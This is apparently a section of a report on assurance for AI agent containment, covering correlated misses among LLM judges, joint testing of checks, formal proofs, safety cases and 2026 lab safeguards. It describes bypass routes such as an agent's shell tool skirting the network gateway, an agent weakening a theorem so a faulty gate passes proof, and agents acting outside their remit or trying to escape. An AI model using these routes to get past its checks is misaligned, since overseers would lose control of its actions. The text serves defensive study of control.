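Two checks that work in different ways may do better than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that both come from the same population. A scanner that searches for the exact text of known passwords will always catch a plain copy but miss one spelled backwards. A judge might recognise the backwards password but accept a plain one if the surrounding text makes it look like a harmless example. If the requests that are hard for one check are easy for the other, the chance that both miss can be lower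 than if their misses were independent.

Using different tools isn't enough to make programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with programs written by AI agents. They used five agent systems, models from several companies and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

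### Do language models miss the same things?

Several recent measurements suggest that judges from different companies are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two judges with more accurate ones could therefore reduce the number of forbidden requests each one misses, but increase the share of those misses that they have in common.

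Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

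where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar judges someone added, it could not exceed about 2.6. In a separate measurement, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put ten judges at 3.51 independent ones, and at 2.89 on a set of safety questions.

Kohli also checked whether the models failed together because some items were hard for people. The right answer for each item came from 100 people, and their disagreement served as a measure of difficulty. It explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which difficulty means difficulty for the population of checks. But it suggests that testers won't find the requests that fool every judge by looking for ones that confuse people.

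A control layer can avoid one weakness of these panels, majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A gateway that refuses a request whenever any check flags it needs only one check to catch a forbidden request, but it also wrongly refuses more legitimate ones. If two judges each refuse 1% of legitimate requests, together they may refuse up to 2%.

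These measurements mostly come from questions and grading tasks, but defences against harmful prompts show a similar pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven such defences, in which failures had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.75 in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. If two checks each miss 1% of cases, even a correlation of 0.30 means that both would miss about 0.31% of cases, 31 times the rate if their failures were independent.

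Some failures affect every check at once. The gateway might skip both judges when the service that runs them is down, or the agent might use the shell tool, whose requests reach neither judge. *SAGE* (2026) shows that if a common cause affects at most a share γ of forbidden attempts, and the checks fail independently the rest of the time, the chance that all of them miss is at most γ plus the product of their individual miss rates. Adding checks reduces the product but not γ. If 0.5% of forbidden attempts go through the shell, even ten excellent judges can't support a claimed miss rate below 0.5%.

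### Testing the checks together

To support a claim about the whole stack of checks, testers have to send the same forbidden requests to every check and record every verdict, along with what reaches the network. In normal operation, the first refusal ends the process, so later checks never see the request. Testers therefore need a mode in which every check runs even after another has refused, so that they can count the requests that all the checks miss.

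Testing two checks together takes many more requests than testing each one separately. If a judge misses none of about 300 forbidden requests, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%. Testing two judges this way takes about 600 requests, but multiplying the results to claim that the pair misses at most 0.01% assumes that their misses are independent. Testing that figure directly would take about 30,000 forbidden requests, with none missed by both judges.

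If one check is fast and the other slow, testers can save time by running the slow one only on requests that the fast one misses. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of forbidden requests. Testers could run 30,000 through it and send the judge the 300 or so that it misses. If the judge refuses them all, it probably misses at most 1% of what the scanner misses, so the pair together probably misses at most about 0.01% of forbidden requests. Sending the judge 300 ordinary forbidden requests, unfiltered by the scanner, would not be a substitute, because the requests the scanner misses may be unusually hard for the judge too.

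The requests also have to include deliberate attempts to defeat the combined checks, made by people or programs that know about all of them. A request designed to fool one judge might not fool the other, so testing only with attacks on each judge separately could make the pair look stronger than it is.

Joint tests reveal least about the strongest checks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard blocked 96% of the attacks, which left too few failures to show whether it tended to fail on the same attacks as the others. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify assuming independence. A developer whose combined checks have stopped 30,000 forbidden requests can claim a miss rate of about 0.01% for requests of that kind. Multiplying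 the checks' separate miss rates to claim one in a million would require assuming that the checks fail independently, which nobody has tested.

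## What does a formal proof add to testing?

Most of the methods so far run the control layer on a sample of inputs and leave the rest untried. A formal proof can cover every input. It is a chain of logical steps from definitions and stated assumptions to a theorem, such as "no forbidden request leaves the gateway". In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

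### How a proof covers every input

Suppose some requests reach the gateway in several pieces, and a developer wants to prove that the gateway always calculates the total size correctly. The proof has two parts:

1. Before any piece arrives, the total is zero, which is correct.
2. If the total is correct after some number of pieces, it is still correct after one more.

Together, these cover requests with any number of pieces. The faulty gateway that adds up only the first two pieces fails part 2 when a third arrives, so the developer can't complete the proof.

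The gateway that stores sizes as a 16-bit number also fails part 2, because its total restarts from zero after 65,535. The developer can fix the code or add the assumption that no request exceeds 65,535 bytes. The assumption makes the proof valid but weakens the theorem, and something else has to block larger requests.

Theorems about real software have such conditions too. A presentation on Lean (2026), a programming language with a proof checker, gives a theorem about zlib, a compression library that an AI system translated into Lean. According to the theorem, compressing and then decompressing any file up to a chosen size limit returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.

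Bounded model checking also covers far more cases than a test suite, but only for sequences of up to a chosen number of events, k. The developer describes the system's possible states and the events that change them. A tool then searches for a sequence of at most k events that leads to a violation. It usually turns the search into one large logical formula for a solver, so it doesn't have to try the 10¹⁸ sequences of thirty events one by one. If it finds a violating sequence, the developer can replay it. If it finds none, no sequence of up to k events leads to a violation in the system as described.

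Suppose the gateway keeps a list of withdrawn approvals with room for 32 entries, and the 33rd withdrawal overwrites the first entry, so the first approval works again. Checking all sequences of up to 30 events would not reveal this fault. A proof would need an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every event, such as "every withdrawn approval is on the list". The 33rd withdrawal makes this statement false, so the proof fails.

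### Three theorems about the gateway

A developer who says that the gateway is "formally verified" could mean at least three things:

- **The decision rule.** The function returns "allow" exactly when A or (B and C) holds. With only eight possible inputs, this proof adds nothing to eight passing tests.
- **Complete mediation over a model.** In a description of the agent's tools, gates and sinks, every route passes through a gate. The check that deletes the gates from a graph is a simple proof of this kind.
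- **The running code.** For every sequence of bytes that arrives at the gateway, the machine code sends out only what the rule permits. This includes the code that reads host names, adds up sizes and looks up approvals.

The table shows which faults would prevent each proof from succeeding.

| Fault | Decision rule | Mediation over a model | Gateway's running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is "A or B" | detected | missed | detected |
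| Size stored as a 16-bit number | missed | missed | detected |
| Shell tool bypasses the gateway and is in the model | missed | detected | missed |
| Shell tool bypasses the gateway and is not in the model | missed | missed | missed |

The proof about the running code is much stronger than the one about the decision rule, but it doesn't replace the proof of mediation. To claim that nothing bypasses the control layer, we need both the running-code proof and the mediation proof, along with evidence that the model matches the deployed machine and that the machine keeps the shell off the network. The operating system normally enforces this restriction, so it needs a proof too.

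### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core that leaves jobs such as managing files to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Later proofs extended this in both directions. For some configurations, seL4 now has a proof that the machine code matches the C code, and another that the specification enforces security. The security theorems cover integrity (a program can't change data without authorisation), availability (it can't interfere with another's access to resources) and confidentiality (it can't learn another's information without authorisation).

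A developer could use these theorems to enforce mediation. The agent's tools, including the shell, would run in one compartment and the gateway in another, and only the gateway would have access to the network card. The shell could then reach the network only through the gateway. But the theorems apply only if someone sets up the compartments correctly. For example, integrity fails if two compartments can write to each other's memory. For some configurations, a further proof covers the program that sets up the compartments.

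The proofs also depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or behave properly, because they could overwrite the kernel. Network cards usually access memory this way, so the gateway's network driver would need its own proof.

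The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing. An agent that can't send a secret to another program might still reveal it by how long it keeps the processor busy. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks through the processor's internal state. The proof relies entirely on a new hardware-software contract, so it holds only for processors that satisfy it.

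The kernel took about 25 person-years, including design, new tools and research, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. It had 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 had been proved correct. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code.

According to the project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own code, but the contrast is still informative because the same team wrote both kinds.

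### Cedar

Amazon used proof more sparingly for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids something, and the authorization engine allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. The gateway's rule would need two permit policies, one for approved requests and one for small requests to listed hosts.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon's team combined proof with testing. The team wrote a model of Cedar's main components in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved properties of it, for instance that the engine denies a request by default and that the order of the policies doesn't matter. Customers use a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The team used differential testing to compare this program with the model on generated inputs, but didn't prove the program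 correct. Each test target runs for six hours a day, and most receive millions of inputs.

They also tested some properties directly on the Rust program. For example, if the program prints a policy and reads it back, it should get the same policy.

| Method | What it examined | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Model of the validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Authorization decisions | 6 |
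| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property testing | Reading, printing and formatting policies | 8 |
| Property testing | Whether policies the validator accepts can cause type errors | 3 |

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, for instance because its author misspelt "host", so a misspelt forbid policy forbids nothing. The theorem that a forbid policy overrides any permit policy still holds, because the request never satisfied the forbid policy. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes in advance by comparing policies with a list of valid names and types.

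Proving that the validator works took 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. This work took 18 person-days, according to a talk by de Moura, Lean's creator. It exposed four bugs, one of which made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

Testing found problems that the proofs couldn't, because the proofs were only about the model. The model and the Rust program gave different sizes for the same piece of text, which a programmer can measure in bytes or in characters. The gateway's size check could easily have the same ambiguity. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid network address.

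The proofs and the tests both missed a fault in the Rust program's "in" operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. The proofs did not cover it, and the tests never generated an input that triggered it. The tests also missed three other bugs because they never called the affected functions. Even a perfect Cedar engine would depend on the application to consult it before every sensitive action and to give it correct facts about the request.

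### Where verified systems go wrong

The seL4 project cites *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) as outside evidence that proofs prevent bugs. The paper tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code, by compiling randomly generated C programs with several of them and comparing the results. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that it translates programs correctly. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage of translation, but CompCert had none there. After about six years of processor time, its development version was the only compiler for which the tests couldn't find a wrong translation.

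Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct. They had looked specifically for protocol bugs, in a study that took more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs.

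Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server was written as if a single read from the network always returned a complete request, so it crashed when only part had arrived. The same server also let a client inject a second command by putting a line break inside the first. A gateway could have the same weakness if its proof covers only what happens after unverified code has split the request into host, size and content.

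Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications, one of which didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests the connections between the verified code and everything else, but not the verified code itself. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The connecting code typically has only a few hundred lines, so testers can examine it much more thoroughly than a whole system. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

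Memory safety is a weaker guarantee than a formal proof, and it can fail at its boundary in the same way. In 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates virtual computers from one another. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in code where that guarantee was suspended. In Rust, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities, according to de Moura.

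### Does proof cost too much?

For decades, the main objection to formal proof was how much work it took. Besides the effort on seL4, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Few companies would put that much work into a gateway whose code changes every month.

Language models have greatly weakened this objection. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. In 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously difficult result in number theory. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days.

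Similar methods work on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the researchers converted existing fuzz tests into theorems about all inputs up to 64 megabytes. The work produced about 180 million lines of proof and exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

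These theorems rule out memory errors, but they don't establish that a program makes the right decisions. A gateway with the rule "A or B" could satisfy such a theorem while sending out unapproved requests of any size.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved more specific properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that two people who start a conversation really are communicating with each other. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust.

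People still have to supervise this work, but much less than before. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure network connections. Supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The proofs still missed some defects, which Philipp resolved through human review, tests against known answers and checks that the software worked with other programs. One defect, according to Vaughan (2026), was that an agent had fixed the number of bits in an encoding at two, which was correct only in some cases.

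### Who checks the specification?

When an AI system writes the proof, people mainly have to check that the theorem is the right one. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians had already stated it in Lean and a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched theirs. But nobody has a ready-made statement of what a particular control layer should do.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the original claim. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so no value of x met the theorem's condition, and the theorem had a valid proof.

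The same could happen with the gateway that stores sizes as a 16-bit number. An agent that can't prove that the gateway enforces its size limit might restrict the theorem to requests whose recorded size equals their true size. The proof would then succeed, but the theorem would leave out the requests that get past the limit.

Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another study, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching what the code did. Having a second language model review the specifications is only a partial remedy, since in a third study such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

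People also make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of a verified cryptography library. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with the library's makers, but its report gives the file and line, so readers can check the claim.

Reading the specification may also take a lot of work. The Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code, although some of those lines describe the processor and other projects could reuse them. Reviewers can supplement their reading with a form of mutation analysis. If they delete the gateway's size check and can still prove the theorem, the specification doesn't require the check.

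For some controls, nobody can write a suitable specification. A theorem about the judge, for instance, would need a precise definition of "confidential information".

### Assumptions that tests check better

A proof takes its assumptions about the outside world as given, so developers need other evidence for them. The seL4 project still runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some check assumptions about hardware, such as how memory caches behave. Others check whether the kernel does what its developers intended, which can differ from what the specification requires.

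For the gateway, the most useful tests would be ones that could contradict an assumption behind the proof.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| Requests arrive in the form that the proof expects | Split, repeat and cut short requests on a real network |
| The production code behaves like the model | Give both the same generated requests and compare their decisions |
| The specification matches what the operator wants | Ask the operator to judge sample requests, including some at the size limit |
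| The model includes every route | Stop the gateway, use every tool and record any traffic that leaves the machine |

Each of these tests still covers only some cases, so neither the proof nor the tests would reveal a route that is missing from the model and that no test uses.

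## What evidence should a containment claim have to present?

A developer could in principle combine mutation analysis, fuzzing, a search for unlisted routes and formal proof. Few have time to do this for every control layer, and it would be wasted effort for an agent that only sorts holiday photos. Developers in aviation and computer security faced the same problem decades ago. They are now expected to provide more evidence when a failure would do more harm or the likely attackers are stronger.

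### Aircraft software

Regulators generally judge airliner software by DO-178C, a standard that the aviation body RTCA published in 2011. A safety assessment first works out the worst likely effect of a failure, which determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
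| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

MC/DC, which shows that each condition can change a decision by itself, is the best-known requirement, but only one of 71 objectives at level A. Even level D has 26. Developers have to derive their tests, including tests with abnormal inputs, from written requirements. They must also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They measure coverage only after these steps. If some code never ran, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

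This order would have helped catch the gateway's faulty rule "A or B". Three small requests, chosen by reading the code, gave the gateway full MC/DC coverage. Under DO-178C, the requirement to refuse large, unapproved requests to listed hosts would need its own test, and the gateway would fail it. The shell tool is harder to catch this way, because someone would first have to write a requirement that all of the agent's traffic pass through the gateway.

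DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any software level. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument that testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that aircraft need. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. The standard mainly covers accidental failures, and aviation deals with deliberate attacks in separate documents.

### Security products

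The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. An independent laboratory examines the product and the developer's evidence. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The table lists the main additions at each level and the strength of attacker that evaluators must consider.

| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker considered |
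|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Evaluators' tests against a description of the interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | Developer's own tests and a description of the design | Basic |
| EAL4 | More detailed design and access to source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Fuller semi-formal design and a formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and formal high-level design | High |

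A semi-formal design uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a diagram of states and transitions. A formal one uses mathematical logic, so developers can prove that one description of the product agrees with another. Developers still test products at the top levels, but a passing suite is only part of the evidence there.

Common Criteria evaluators grade an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. They search for weaknesses and try to exploit them, and the product has to resist attackers up to a stated strength. A reader can then compare that strength with that of the attackers the product is expected to face. EAL6 and EAL7, the two highest assurance levels, assume the same strength of attacker, so EAL7 mainly adds evidence about the design.

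Two of the requirements address bypass paths directly. From EAL2 upward, the developer must explain how the design prevents anyone from bypassing the security functions or tampering with them. From EAL3 upward, the developer must also show that the tests cover every external interface to those functions. For the gateway, this would mean comparing the tests with an inventory of those interfaces as well as with the code.

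A security evaluation applies only to the product and circumstances that the developer describes. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria EAL4 certificate based on requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, an assumption that does not hold for an agent trying to escape containment.

### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

A fixed list of required evidence works best for products that resemble earlier ones. An assurance case gives developers more freedom to choose their evidence, but they have to explain why it is enough. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the usual parts as claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and arguments that connect the two. Side claims state the assumptions or extra justification that an argument needs, and defeaters record doubts about any part of the case.

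In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a stricter version in which each step of the argument is deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one instead of merely suggesting it. For example, a developer might argue that a testing process is sound because the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in use. These three claims guarantee the conclusion only with a side claim that nothing else could make the process unsound, and that side claim needs its own evidence. During development, a case can contain the placeholder side claim "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

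Bloomfield and Rushby also require evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure they recommend is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is near zero for worthless evidence and 1 for evidence that could not appear if the claim were false.

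Suppose every test of the gateway passed, and a correct gateway would always pass. For the claim that the gateway applies the right rule, the measure depends on how often a faulty gateway would also pass. The four MC/DC tests missed one of eight mutants, so if real faults were like those mutants, P(e | not c) would be 1/8 and the measure would be about 0.78. For the claim that every route has a gate, the measure is zero, because the same tests would pass whether or not the agent had a shell. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact numbers, but the calculation shows why the same results can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

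A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak, for instance because the tester validated the oracle on an earlier version with different requirements. Or it may contradict the claim, as a request that gets past the gateway would. Developers have to either answer each defeater or change the system or the case. If a doubt remains, they have to record it and decide whether to accept it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. The original case claims that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and it leaves a doubt about that claim (a "defeater") unresolved. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case fails. But Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so practitioners have to set their own thresholds.

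Counting resolved doubts doesn't account for doubts that nobody listed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that would record eight resolved doubts, or "defeaters", out of ten as 8|10. It doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A developer who listed ten doubts about the gateway's code and answered them all, but never thought of the shell, would score 10|10.

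### A short case for the gateway

Suppose the developers have moved the gate to the network exit, where traffic from the shell must also pass through it, and can now match each request to its approval. Their main claim is that no request forbidden by the three-part rule leaves the agent's machine over the network. The table sets out a short case for this version.

| Bypass path | Claim that rules it out | Evidence | Main assumption |
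|---|---|---|---|
| Check is absent | Every route to the network passes through the gate | With the gate deleted from the graph, no entry reaches the network. With the real gate stopped and every tool in use, an outside recorder detects no traffic. | The inventory includes every way out of the machine. |
| Check is wrong | The gate allows only what the rule permits | All eight tests of the decision function pass. A proof covers the code that reads host names, adds up sizes and looks up approvals. | The written rule is what the operator wants, and the proved code is the code in use. |
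| Check is switched off | The gate keeps running as designed | Attempts from the agent's account to stop the gate or edit its code, host list or approvals fail. Traffic stops if the gate crashes or can't read its list. | The operating system enforces permissions, and no operator turns off the gate. |

The main claim follows deductively from these three. A forbidden request can reach the network only if there was no gate on its route, the gate worked as designed but wrongly allowed the request, or something stopped the gate from working as designed. The three claims rule out all of these cases, so any remaining doubt must be about whether the claims are true.

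The developers can add up their doubts to get a cautious upper limit on their doubt about the whole case. Suppose they think there is at most a 10% chance that a route is missing from the inventory, a 3% chance that the gate is wrong and a 2% chance that something can switch it off. The total is at most 15%. A perfect proof of the gate's code would reduce this only to 12%, while halving the doubt about the inventory would reduce it to 10%. The developers should therefore work on the inventory first, perhaps by removing a shared folder or a tool that few people use.

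These percentages are judgments, so their total is not a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of twelve methods for calculating confidence in a whole case, which found that all twelve could produce implausible results. Their approach avoids some of this difficulty by making the argument's steps deductive and assessing its soundness separately from confidence in it.

Developers could make a less demanding case for a less dangerous agent. They might, for example, replace the proof with fuzzing, an independent oracle and a suite that kills every mutant that allows too much. They would no longer need to show that the proof's assumptions hold, but they would need to show that the fuzzer can find faults planted in the gate. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this kind of substitution, as well as weaker claims where less is at stake, but they don't allow a developer to delete a claim that the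 argument needs. Even the least demanding case for the gateway would have to cover unlisted routes.

### Can a developer be trusted to argue against itself?

In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, but that record was much weaker evidence of safety than they took it to be.

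Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem goes beyond one badly written case. One of her main criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A related worry is that writing the safety case can displace the work of making the system safe. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that the Nimrod report blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety".

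Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop safety-case regulation for offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, accepts the point about bias but argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a strong regulator has to challenge every case. He objects that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator and relies too heavily on the Nimrod. He also disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and says he found no source for it. Although Wilkinson is defending a system he worked on, he concedes that few rigorous studies have examined whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else.

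The best evidence he cites is a 2003 review for the British safety regulator. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. The review's findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write them at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

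Wilkinson's remedy is hard to apply to AI containment because it depends on a regulator with the expertise and power to reject a case. A developer can partly make up for this with a countercase, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. For the gateway, it could get the same access as the agent and a week to find a route missing from the inventory. The developer could also test the reviewers by giving them a version of the case that leaves out the shell and seeing whether they notice.

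### What organisations asked for in 2026

Several organisations published new safeguards or guidance in the autumn of 2026, after agents had acted outside their remit during training and evaluations. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable.

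That difficulty applies more to claims about a model's behaviour than to claims about its containment. The gateway is ordinary software, and its rule stays the same for a more capable model. Such a model may be better at finding faults in the gateway, so the claim should require stronger evidence, but this doesn't make strong evidence impossible.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in more detail. Each case has to cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability,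 OpenAI has to begin its procedure for pausing the affected runs. The dissenting report is a practical way to counter confirmation bias, although its author still works for the company.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of safeguard: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it can't yet rely on a model's alignment. It also says that a review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

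OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the isolation. This is a harder test than a fixed suite because the attackers can adapt and may be about as capable as the models OpenAI needs to contain. If they find no way out, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried and what access they had, as it does with human testers.

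OpenAI has a central emergency system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It applies complete mediation to shutdown by working at the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having its own stop function. If the central system becomes unavailable, model output stops. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay comes from temporarily saving the result of a permission check, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

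The UK's AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident and committed to three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. Later that month, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to help the industry develop practices that could eventually inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

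The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, applies to organisations that test what AI agents can do in cyber security. It doesn't cover production environments, where agents do their ordinary work. It recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends that they limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse emergency shutdowns.

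None of these measures sets a minimum strength for the boundary tests, such as a mutation score, a number of attack attempts or a required attacker skill level. The most precise figures are response times, such as the 35-second limit. Another is in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, which reports that OpenAI halts a process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. Such a law would still need a way to decide when a system is secure enough, and the Common Criteria's grades of attacker would be a reasonable starting point.

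### How much evidence is enough?

Testing alone can be enough when failures do little harm and people can undo them. Suppose an agent edits a copy of a website, and a person reviews every change before publication. If the gate wrongly lets the agent delete a page, someone can restore it in a minute. A proof would probably take more work than fixing the mistakes it prevented. For the same reason, DO-178C and the Common Criteria require much less evidence at their lower levels.

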